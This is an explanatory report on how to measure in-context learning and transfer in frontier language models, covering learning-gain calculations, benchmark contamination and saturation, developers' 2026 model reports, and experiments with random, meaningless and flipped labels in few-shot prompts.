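# Measuring transfer and in-context learning in frontier AI models

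## What are in-context learning and transfer, and why measure them?

A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. In-context learning is an improvement in the model's performance on a task due to material in its input, such as a manual or a few solved problems, without any change to the model itself. Transfer is the change in performance on one task that comes from training on another. Both terms describe how a model gets better at something, but most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measure only how good a model is when tested. This is true even for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

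### Where a model can learn

Developers build a language model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes pre-training as the stage that gives a model its broad base of knowledge. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other content through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected processing units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units.

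Developers then train the resulting base model further to prepare it for use. Fine-tuning means training an existing model on a chosen dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. For mathematics and computer code, a program can often check the answer and assign the reward.

All of this changes the weights, which then stay fixed when people use the finished model. Anything the model gains from a user's prompt lasts only while that text remains in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. If the user starts a new conversation without the manual, the improvement is gone. Transfer therefore concerns changes to the weights, and in-context learning concerns the prompt. Commercial products mix the two, since developers keep fine-tuning their models after release and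 also connect them to databases whose contents end up in the prompt.

### Examples, documents and feedback

Worked examples are the best-known source of in-context learning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and sorted its tests by the number of examples in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. For GPT-3 this was typically 10 to 100, as many as would fit in its context window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). A few-shot translation prompt might list some English phrases with their French equivalents, then end with an English phrase for the model to translate.

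A document such as a rulebook or programming manual states a rule and leaves the model to work out how to apply it, whereas examples show inputs and outputs and leave the model to infer the rule. In-context learning of new knowledge or rules from a document is called context learning. Brown and colleagues tried a small version of this by giving GPT-3 the definition of an invented word and asking for a sentence that used it. Given the definition of a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote a sentence about playing one at home. The prompt also contained examples of other invented words in use, so the test did not isolate learning from a definition.

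A model can also improve through trial and error within a prompt. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave a model a numerical score after each answer, then prompted it again with all its earlier answers and their scores. Its answers improved as this record grew. Feedback can also be written criticism, but Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, found that the flagship models of the time struggled to use corrections on hard reasoning tasks. Models that they trained specifically to learn from criticism did much better, so training can change how well a model learns in context.

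In-context learning can be defined narrowly or broadly. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) defines it very broadly. Under its definition, a task involves in-context learning whenever the best possible predictor with access to the earlier material would beat the best possible predictor that has only the current input and its position in the sequence. Learning from few-shot examples is then a narrow subset. The definition also covers using instructions and explanations, role-play, and working out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy that does not fit in a suitcase. This breadth is useful for theory, but it means that almost every prompt involves some in-context learning, so an evaluator has to specify which material is under test.

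### The learning gain

One formula serves for both abilities:

**learning gain = score with the material − score without the material**

Everything else has to stay the same between the two tests.

Suppose model A correctly answers 30 of 100 questions about an unfamiliar tax code from memory, and 75 when the prompt includes the code. Its learning gain is 45 points. Model B answers 70 correctly without the code and 80 with it, a gain of 10. A leaderboard of final scores would put B first, although A improved far more with the code. However, B could not have gained more than 30 points. A achieved 64% of its possible gain (45 of 70 points) and B achieved 33% (10 of 30), so A is still ahead, but by less than the raw gains suggest.

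For transfer, the "material" is a body of training data, and the score without it is the same model's score before that training. For example, if a developer fine-tunes a model on algebra problems, its geometry score might rise from 50 to 62 while its score on a test of Chinese falls from 64 to 61. The transfer is then +12 points to geometry and −3 to Chinese. Such a loss is usually called forgetting. Any improvement in algebra does not count as transfer, because the developer trained the model on algebra.

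The choice of subjects comes from psychology. *Cognitive Training*, a paper on attempts to raise people's general mental ability through practice, gives algebra and geometry as an example of near transfer, which occurs between closely related domains, and algebra and Chinese as an example of far transfer, which occurs between loosely related ones. The distinction is a matter of degree, with no agreed unit for measuring it. In people, far transfer has been hard to find. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training, and found that better-designed experiments tended to show smaller benefits. Good designs included an active control group, which did a different activity during the training period. Tests of models need the same caution, because a weak "without" condition will inflate a gain just as easily.

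Transfer also differs from the generalisation that machine learning has always tested, which is performance on new examples of the same task. Ye (2024) draws this distinction in *Cross-Task Generalization Abilities of Large Language Models*, with the example of a model that is trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative and may then cope with reviews it has never processed. When Ye and co-workers trained models on a mixture of language tasks before fine-tuning them on new ones, the earlier training improved results on about half of the new tasks and worsened them on about one in eight. Results for newer models are also mixed. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports transfer between mathematics and code but little to less structured domains. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the same mathematical training changed two models' performance in opposite directions on many other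 tasks.

### GPT-3's few-shot results

Interest in in-context learning grew sharply with GPT-3. Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of labelled examples to make it perform a particular task. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-3's 175 billion weights fixed and changed only the prompt. The table gives some of their 2020 scores, as percentages of correct answers, and the learning gain calculated from them.

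| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Gain from zero-shot to few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 6.9 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 27.1 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 10.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | 58.9 |
| Restoring a reversed word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

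The gains vary widely, and a high score doesn't mean the examples helped much. GPT-3 scored highest on LAMBADA, where the examples added 10 points, but on the symbol-removal puzzle they took it from near failure to two-thirds correct. It could not restore reversed words, however many examples it was given. On many tasks, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores was wider for larger models, which Brown and colleagues took as a hint that larger models are better at in-context learning.

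Some of these gains come from comparisons that did not keep all else equal. On LAMBADA, the zero-shot prompt had a different format from the others, so the 10.2 points combine the effects of the examples and the format. On TriviaQA, the few-shot score comes from the official test server and the other scores from a separate development set. We also can't tell from a gain alone what the examples contributed. Brown and colleagues chose word puzzles because such artificial tasks were unlikely to appear in the training text, and concluded that GPT-3 did seem to learn them during the test. For WebQuestions, they suggested that the questions or the style of the answers may have been unfamiliar to the model, in which case it may have learned little more from the examples than the expected form of an answer.

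### What can distort a gain

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Brown and colleagues tried to filter test sets out of GPT-3's training data, but a bug let some overlaps through, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They dropped several tests that were largely or wholly in the training data. They found little overlap for arithmetic. When they searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test, they found only 17. Contamination inflates an ordinary benchmark score, but it will often shrink an in-context learning gain, because a model that has memorised the answers already scores well without the manual, so adding the manual raises its score only slightly.

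The harness, which many sources call a scaffold, is the software around a model during a test. It determines what text reaches the model, what record the model keeps of earlier steps and which tools it can use. *Why benchmarking is hard*, an article by the research group Epoch AI, reports that changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The harness can also affect measured learning gains. If it cuts off the end of a long manual or discards the record of failed attempts, it removes the material whose effect the evaluator wants to measure.

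Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques the institute uses, including prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a programming tool, and choosing the best of several answers. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

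In principle, elicitation draws out what the weights already hold, while learning adds something they lack, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Song and colleagues found that a model's answers still improved when it scored its own attempts. No outside information entered the prompt in that case, so the improvement looks more like elicitation than learning. If the baseline is poorly elicited, a model will appear to have a large capacity to learn. An evaluator can limit this confusion by first finding the best available prompt and tools, then using them in both conditions so that the conditions differ only in the material under test.

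### Skill and the acquisition of skill

A few months before GPT-3, Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* for measuring how a system acquires skill rather than the skill itself. He pointed out that a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in prior knowledge, can get a system to almost any level of skill at a given task. A person must use some general ability to become good at chess, but a chess program need not have any.

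Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much new situations differ from earlier ones. In his formal scheme, a system practises by responding to a situation, receiving a score and other feedback, and updating itself. It then stops updating and is tested on new situations. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise the same amount, the one that ends up with more skill counts as more intelligent. A learning gain captures only part of this, because it leaves out how much practice the system needed. A gain of forty points is the same size whether it took two examples or two hundred, although learning from two is far more efficient.

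Chollet also insisted that test tasks be new to the system's developers as well as to the system. A developer who knows the tasks can solve them in advance and write the solutions into the program, so the test measures the developer's intelligence instead. He designed a set of grid puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, on these principles. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) write in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that most AI tests measure what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, the use of stored skills on familiar problems, while ARC-AGI is meant to measure fluid intelligence, the solving of novel ones.

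*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and little else. The objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. It seems fair against a single benchmark but is much weaker against the definition, which an evaluator could also apply to tax codes or laboratory protocols. Chollet offered the definition as a useful one among several, not as the only true one.

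### Why it matters for safety

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that evaluation is a form of prediction, because people test a system to learn how it will behave after the test. Predicting how a general-purpose model will behave is hard even without considering learning. Users can combine tasks at will (Burden's example is solving an equation through Latin poetry), and the number of tests needed for a given level of coverage rises exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. Three features with ten settings each produce 1,000 combinations, six produce a million, and any combination may lead to an unsafe response.

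Learning makes the prediction harder still, because a user can change what the model is able to do on a task that evaluators have already tested. If evaluators find that a model cannot operate an unfamiliar industrial control system, the result may be accurate but not an upper limit on what the model can do. A user might paste in the operator's manual, add a few solved cases, or let the model try commands and read the error messages. If the developer has published the weights, a user can also fine-tune the model, which need not take much data. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples produced by stronger ones. The developer cannot recall published weights if someone discovers a dangerous use. Even without new material, a first test can miss much of what a model can already do. *The Elicitation Game* notes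 that people have found previously hidden capabilities in models, sometimes long after release.

Learning may not always add much. The difficulties that Klissarov and colleagues observed with written criticism suggest that some models, with some kinds of material, would score about the same with help as without it. But testing only without the material cannot show whether a model is one of these or would improve by 40 points. Scores can also be too high. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release tests often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness, partly because of contamination and partly because the tests cover a narrow set of tasks. The same benchmark score can therefore overstate how useful a model is for everyday work and understate what a determined user with the right documents could achieve.

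## Why do standard benchmarks reveal so little about either?

A standard benchmark score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Measuring how much a model gained from learning requires comparing that score with a baseline, which developers seldom publish. Several other features of current testing, some of them sensible in themselves, make it hard to work out the gain from what developers do publish.

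### A level with no baseline

Suppose models C and D take a 100-question test on a new programming language. With the language's manual in the prompt, both answer 80 questions correctly, so a leaderboard would list them as equals. Without the manual, C still answers 78 correctly, but D answers only 30. The manual therefore raises C's score by 2 points out of a possible 22 (9%) and D's by 50 out of a possible 70 (71%).

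C and D are equally useful to a company that wants code in this language today. If the language's designers publish a new version with different rules, D looks like the safer choice, because most of its score depended on the manual, while nearly all of C's came from knowledge already in its weights. But C may use manuals just as well and have had little left to learn from this one. For example, if the answer key is wrong for 20 of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 80, so C's two-point gain was the largest possible.

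A gain is also a net figure. With the manual, C may have kept its 78 correct answers and added two, or it may have gained 12 and lost 10. Only the answers to individual questions would show which happened. In either case, a net change of two questions in a hundred could easily be due to chance.

### Secret training data

C might score 78 without the manual from memory, because the manual was in its training data, or by generalising from similar languages that it handles well. An outsider usually can't tell which. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's training and tests, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so questions written in August should be new to it, but people outside the company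 have to guess about anything older. Synthetic data make this harder, since a model can turn one known problem into hundreds of variations, and a filter that removes copies of a test may miss them.

The same secrecy prevents outsiders from recognising transfer when it happens. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, two months after Fable 5.1. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the score in simulated robotics rose from 27.6% to 64.9% between the two versions. This rise could be a striking case of far transfer, if Anthropic trained the newer model only on more software and mathematics, or the ordinary result of practice, if it added robot simulations to the training data.

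SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, lost credibility partly because of contamination. Its problems come from open-source projects whose repairs are public. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it no longer considered the benchmark useful. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the test programs it audited rejected correct repairs. Both flaws shrink the learning gain that the benchmark can measure, because contamination raises a model's score without help and faulty tests lower the highest score it can reach with help. Anthropic's September card has a heading for three other versions (SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal) and none for Verified.

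Developers may also have unequal access to a test. When the software company Vellum compared results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it relayed a disclosure from Epoch AI, which runs the test, that OpenAI funded the test's development and has exclusive access to part of it. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained its models on the problems, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

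### Separate scores for separate subjects

Developers organise their results by subject. The capabilities chapter of Anthropic's card covers software engineering, long documents, web search, professional work, healthcare, languages and the life sciences, with one or more tests for each. It reports how well Fable 5.1 repairs software and how well it does organic chemistry, but no score shows whether training in one improved the other.

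Models that do well in mathematics may also do well in biology even if training on one subject doesn't help with the other, because a developer who builds a larger model usually adds data on both. To measure transfer, the developer would have to train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with extra mathematics data and one without, and test both on biology.

That is expensive for a frontier model. There may be a cheaper method, since Anthropic takes "snapshots" of a model at various points during training. Comparing biology scores from just before and just after a stage of mathematical training would give a rough measure of transfer, provided the stage contained little else. But unless the card specifies otherwise, its results come from the final snapshots, which reflect all of the training. Only the developer could make the comparison, because only the developer has the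 earlier snapshots and knows what came between them.

### Long-context tests and retrieval

Tests with very long prompts supply a document and ask about it, but most of them check something simpler than context learning. Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context* introduced a Stanford leaderboard that compares ten models with context windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens. It uses 100 items from each of five tasks drawn from existing benchmarks, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

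One of the tasks, OpenAI-MRCR, gives the model a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs. Several of the requests are identical. At the end, the model has to reproduce one of the pieces, such as the second poem about tapirs, with a given string of characters in front of it. A program scores how closely the reply matches the original, or gives zero if the string is missing. Mai and Attia describe this as a harder version of the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model must find one item hidden in a long text, and they class both as retrieval evaluations. The task doesn't require the model to get better at writing poems, and nothing in the conversation could help it do so.

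Two other tasks mix the passages that answer a question with irrelevant ones. One needs only a single passage, while the other requires the model to combine several. The questions and passages come from datasets that have been public since 2018, so a model might already know some answers, and its score with the passages doesn't show how many. The last two tasks, summarizing a novel and answering multiple-choice questions about its plot, require more than retrieval. The main characters have also been renamed, which makes it harder for a model to rely on its memory of a famous book and partly makes up for the lack of a baseline.

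None of the five requires a model to apply a rule from the text to a case that the text doesn't contain. MTOB, which Mai and Attia list but did not select, comes closer, since a model has to learn to translate a language from a grammar book. The more recent CL-bench also tests learning from documents directly. Retrieval still matters for learning, because a model can't apply a rule that it fails to find on page 300 of a manual. A poor retrieval score is therefore a good reason to expect poor learning from long documents, but a good score doesn't show whether a model can learn from them.

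### What an average hides

Developers and independent testers often combine many results into one number, which can hide large differences in performance. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The paper also notes that a simple average gives every task the same weight. On BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, understanding sports counts as much as reasoning about causes.

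A case from September 2026 bears more directly on learning. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both score 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games descended from Chollet's puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 7.8%, according to OpenAI figures that Vellum reproduces. Vellum also mentions a report that gives Astra 98.6%, probably with a different harness. A change of harness between the two models or training on similar games could explain some of the 92-point gap, but whatever its cause, readers could not have predicted it from the equal index scores.

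Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the result for every test item and label the features that make each item easy or hard. In one set of spatial puzzles, such labels showed that AI systems did much worse on problems about boundaries than on problems about "top" and "bottom". Labels would also help researchers study transfer. If a model improves at economics because it was trained in algebra, most of its new successes should be on questions that require algebra, but an overall economics score doesn't show which questions it newly got right.

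Few researchers have published results in such detail. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Gundersen and Kjensmo, which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. That figure is old, but the reasons Burnell and colleagues give for incomplete reporting still seem plausible. Labelling items takes work, conferences limit space, and some researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems. Questions published online with their answers may also end up in the next model's training data. A developer could avoid most of that risk by releasing the labels and scores while keeping the questions private.

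### Saturated tests

Even the level of a score stops being informative once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for it to separate them. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A textbook in the prompt or another round of training could add at most 2 points to the FrontierMath score and nothing to the ExploitBench score, however much the model learned from it.

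The problem also affects safety testing. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, could run campaigns to influence public opinion. This version had been trained to be helpful without the usual restraints. It scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

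Developers respond with harder tests, and the version numbers in Anthropic's card (Terminal-Bench 4.0, OSWorld 2.0, FrontierSWE v2) suggest how often they replace them. Models' scores differ again on a new version, but they can't be compared with scores on the old one. If a developer tested one model on the old version and its successor on the new one, someone has to run the older model on the new version to compare the two.

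### What the latest model reports measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published results for new models in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 has 14 benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its capability tests under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is organized similarly but adds chapters on harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google also released Gemini 4 Carbon, introduced as its strongest model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's card at length on the biology results of Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards.

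The table below groups some of the main results by what they measure. It includes the September models where their results add a different kind of comparison.

| Model | Reported result | What it measures | Gain from context or transfer? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Remote Labor Index (freelance projects): 41.3% | Level | No | Vonk |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierCode 2.0 (code changes fit to merge): 45.3% at high effort, 49.1% at the top setting | Level at two settings | No, the material is the same | Vonk |
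| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Experts' biology projects: an estimated 15 working days to reproduce without the model | Benefit to people | No, the people gain | Mowshowitz |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Harmful requests: better handling with safety instructions in the prompt | Change in conduct | Yes, from context | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement assessments | Level against thresholds called High and Critical | No | OpenAI |
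| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games): 99.9% | Level, on tasks that call for learning | Not separately | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer): 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task | Level and speed | No | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Assessments in four areas of risk | Level against "critical capability levels" | No | Google |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AutomationBench (business workflows): 53.9% | Level | No | Vonk |

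Only one row shows a gain from context. Safety instructions made Mythos 5.1 handle harmful requests better, which counts as in-context learning under Lampinen and colleagues' broad definition, but this change in behavior does not show whether the model could learn chemistry from a textbook. No row measures transfer. The OSWorld time measures how efficiently a model does a task, while Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently it learns one. OpenAI's comparison is still impressive, since GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes per task to score 65.7%.

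The biology row comes closest in form to a learning gain, but here the people improve and the model is the material they use. Of 16 participants in a task on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 told Anthropic that they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. The baseline is weak because no second group attempted the task without the model, so it rests on what participants and graders believed would have happened.

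### The industry's own account

This pattern follows from what developers want to learn. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for developers of frontier models, and its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how members test for serious risks. A relative capability assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the developer judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability that experts consider the main obstacle to an attack, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless imitation of the whole attack, some with the model and some without it.

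Threat simulations therefore include the measured baseline that the bacteriophage task lacked, and the Forum's account shows that developers understand the value of with-and-without comparisons. They apply these comparisons to people, but none of the three definitions includes testing the model itself with and without new material. The 2026 reports from OpenAI and Google appear to derive from this scheme, since both compare models with thresholds in named areas of risk.

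This is a particular weakness in relative assessments. Suppose a developer judged an older model safe to release after it scored 40% on a biology benchmark. A new model scores 38% and passes the comparison. If adding a set of laboratory manuals to the prompt would raise the older model's score to 45% and the new one's to 75%, the developer has approved a considerably more dangerous model because it scored lower without them. The Forum warns that models with similar general scores may differ in narrow areas relevant to risk, but it relies on experts to notice these differences, and they would be more likely to do so if someone had also run the test with the manuals.

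### The case for level scores

Level scores have advantages. The Forum observes that developers can run automated tests fairly quickly, whereas studies with human participants take expertise and time. It also recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader abilities, so that a developer can draw conclusions about a specialised area without testing every part of it. A high score on varied, unfamiliar tasks is also evidence of generalisation. No developer could have trained a model on every project in a large and changing collection of freelance work, so a model that completes 41% of those projects must be applying what it learned elsewhere and making some use of each client's instructions.

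I think this defence largely succeeds for someone choosing a model to use as it is, on work that resembles the test. Such a buyer has little reason to care whether the skill came from the prompt or the weights, as long as the model has it.

A model's score alone can stand in for its learning gain when its baseline is close to zero. If a test asks about newly invented rules, no model can score much without the rulebook, so nearly all of its score with the rulebook is gain. This requires tasks that really are new and questions that a model can't get right by guessing, unlike four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing earns 25% on average.

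Benchmark scores are less comparable across models than they seem. Vonk notes that seven of the 14 rows in Anthropic's table have no score for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon, and that the Fable column shows results for Mythos 5.2 in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic explains in the September card that it generally takes other companies' figures from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, so the harness and elicitation effort may differ between columns. This problem affects learning gains less, because one evaluator can produce both scores by testing the same model.

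The defence fails when someone needs to know how much a model could improve. A developer, for example, needs to know this before releasing a model to users who may give it documents that the test left out. Nobody can tell from a benchmark score which part of the training produced a skill, either, however varied the tasks are.

Cost is a poor reason to leave out the second score for in-context learning. Putting a 200,000-token manual in each of 1,000 prompts uses 200 million tokens, which cost $1,600 at the $8 per million input tokens listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the evaluator stores the manual once and reuses it, at the $0.20 per million that Vonk lists for stored text, the bill for reading it falls to about $40, plus the cost of the answers. The run without the manual costs even less. Most of the money goes to experts, who must write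 material that is new to every model. For transfer, the second score requires a second round of training, so the objection about cost is much stronger.

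## Do models learn from examples in a prompt, or recall what they know?

Testing a model with and without worked examples shows how much the examples help, but not how they help. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 60% accuracy from an instruction alone, and with 90% accuracy once the prompt contains 16 labelled reviews. The examples may have taught the model to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Or the model may already have been able to do this, and the examples only made clear what the user wanted. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls these possibilities task learning and task recognition. In task learning, the model works out a new link between inputs and labels from the pairs in the prompt. In task recognition, it identifies a familiar task and applies what it learned in training.

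Whether a model learns from examples or recalls what it knows affects what an evaluator can find out in advance. If the examples only prompt recall, the ability was already in the weights, and a thorough enough test could have found it. If the model learns from the examples, the ability may depend on material that only one user has. Correct examples support both processes, so researchers can't distinguish them from an ordinary few-shot score and have to alter the examples or the task.

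### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) kept the example inputs but drew each label at random. In a task with two labels, this makes about half the examples wrong, and the pairs no longer show which label goes with which input. A model that learns from the pairs should therefore lose most of the gain it got from the examples.

Across 26 datasets, and models from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, using random labels instead of correct ones mostly lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and the layout, which is all that task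 recognition requires.

This result depended on the models of the time. Pan and colleagues point out that most of these experiments used models of 13 billion weights or fewer, with 16 examples. When they tried larger models and up to 32 examples, accuracy stayed roughly flat with random labels but kept rising with correct ones.

An evaluator can use the design to estimate how much of a gain comes from recognition and how much from the pairs. If a model scores 60% with no examples, 80% with randomly labelled ones and 90% with correct ones, about 20 points come from recognition and 10 from the pairs. These figures are approximate because random labels can mislead a model that learns from pairs and push its score below what recognition alone would give.

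### Meaningless labels and invented functions

Pan and colleagues also replaced the labels with digits, letters or symbols and removed the instruction. One review might be labeled "1" and another "0", with nothing in the prompt to show that the task concerns sentiment. They chose at random which label stood for which class in each prompt, after finding that models already associate "0" with negative. Small models did poorly regardless of the number of examples, while large ones improved steadily as they received more. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and Meta's OPT-66B were as accurate as they were with ordinary labels.

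*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, 2023) used "foo" and "bar" as labels and found a similar effect of size. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, versions of PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion weights scored about as well as guessing, while the version with 540 billion scored well above that.

However, a model that learns that "foo" means positive has learned only a new name for a category it already had. Pan and colleagues concede that this could be an advanced form of task recognition. An evaluator can remove the familiar category too by inventing a function, such as one that labels a triple of numbers (a, b, c) "foo" whenever 2a − b + 4c exceeds 5, and "bar" otherwise. The triple (3, 8, 1) gives 2, so it counts as "bar". A model has to infer the boundary between the two labels from the examples.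 Wei and colleagues tested rules of this type, known as linear classification, and found that sufficiently large models could learn them. This is the strongest of the early evidence for task learning, although a model may still be choosing among boundary-fitting methods it acquired in training.

### Flipped labels

Flipping the labels makes the examples contradict the model's prior knowledge. The evaluator labels every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive", then asks the model to label a new one.

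Suppose a model is right 90% of the time from prior knowledge, and the evaluator grades it against the flipped labels. If the model ignores the examples, it scores about 10%, because only its mistakes match the flipped labels. If it follows them, it scores 90%, because it still misclassifies one review in ten, and reversing a wrong label doesn't give the flipped one. Some researchers grade against the original labels instead, which swaps the two scores.

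| What the model does | Score against flipped labels | Score against original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the examples | 10% | 90% |
| Follows them half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Follows them every time | 90% | 10% |

A score of 50% is therefore ambiguous, but results for individual prompts can help explain it. A model that follows some sets of examples and ignores others will score near 10% on some prompts and near 90% on the rest, whereas a model that guesses will score near 50% on all of them.

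Wei and colleagues graded answers against the original labels, so a low score with flipped examples means that the model followed them. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with flipped ones. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%, so it fell 67.8 of a possible 80.6 points, or 84% of the maximum drop. The original GPT-3 models never fell much below 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override prior knowledge to follow flipped examples.

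Later work on smaller models offers weaker evidence than its conclusions suggest. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion weights with up to eight examples, and concluded that models of this size cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. No answer can match both, so even a model that flipped every label would score zero. The underlying figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with eight examples, are more informative. The last three columns show its answers after flipped examples.

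| Test | Accuracy with correct examples | Matches true label | Matches flipped label | Matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% | 0% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 0% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% | 14.1% |
| AG News (topic) | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% | 35.3% |

On sentiment, the flipped examples moved the model about halfway from the original labels to the flipped ones. Accuracy on these tests had dropped by only 5 to 10 points after one flipped example and by more than 40 after eight, so it might have dropped further with more examples, such as the 32 that Wei and colleagues gave their models. On the tests with more than two labels, many answers matched neither the original labels nor the flipped ones, which suggests that the examples disrupted the old mapping without establishing the new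 one.

Other experiments also suggest that models can learn flipped labels but need many examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested, including some with designs quite different from those of mainstream language models, could learn flipped tasks. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that the LLaMA and Falcon models it tested were usually significantly less accurate with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even with as many examples as fitted in the prompt.

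Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested open models in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* and found that examples influenced the models more than written definitions did. They took the definitions that political scientists use to classify texts and attached each one to a different label. With no examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definitions on only 3% to 13% of texts, depending on the dataset, and kept to the labels' original meanings on 21% to 56%. When the researchers added examples with the old labels, the model's score under the new definitions was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, the score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70.

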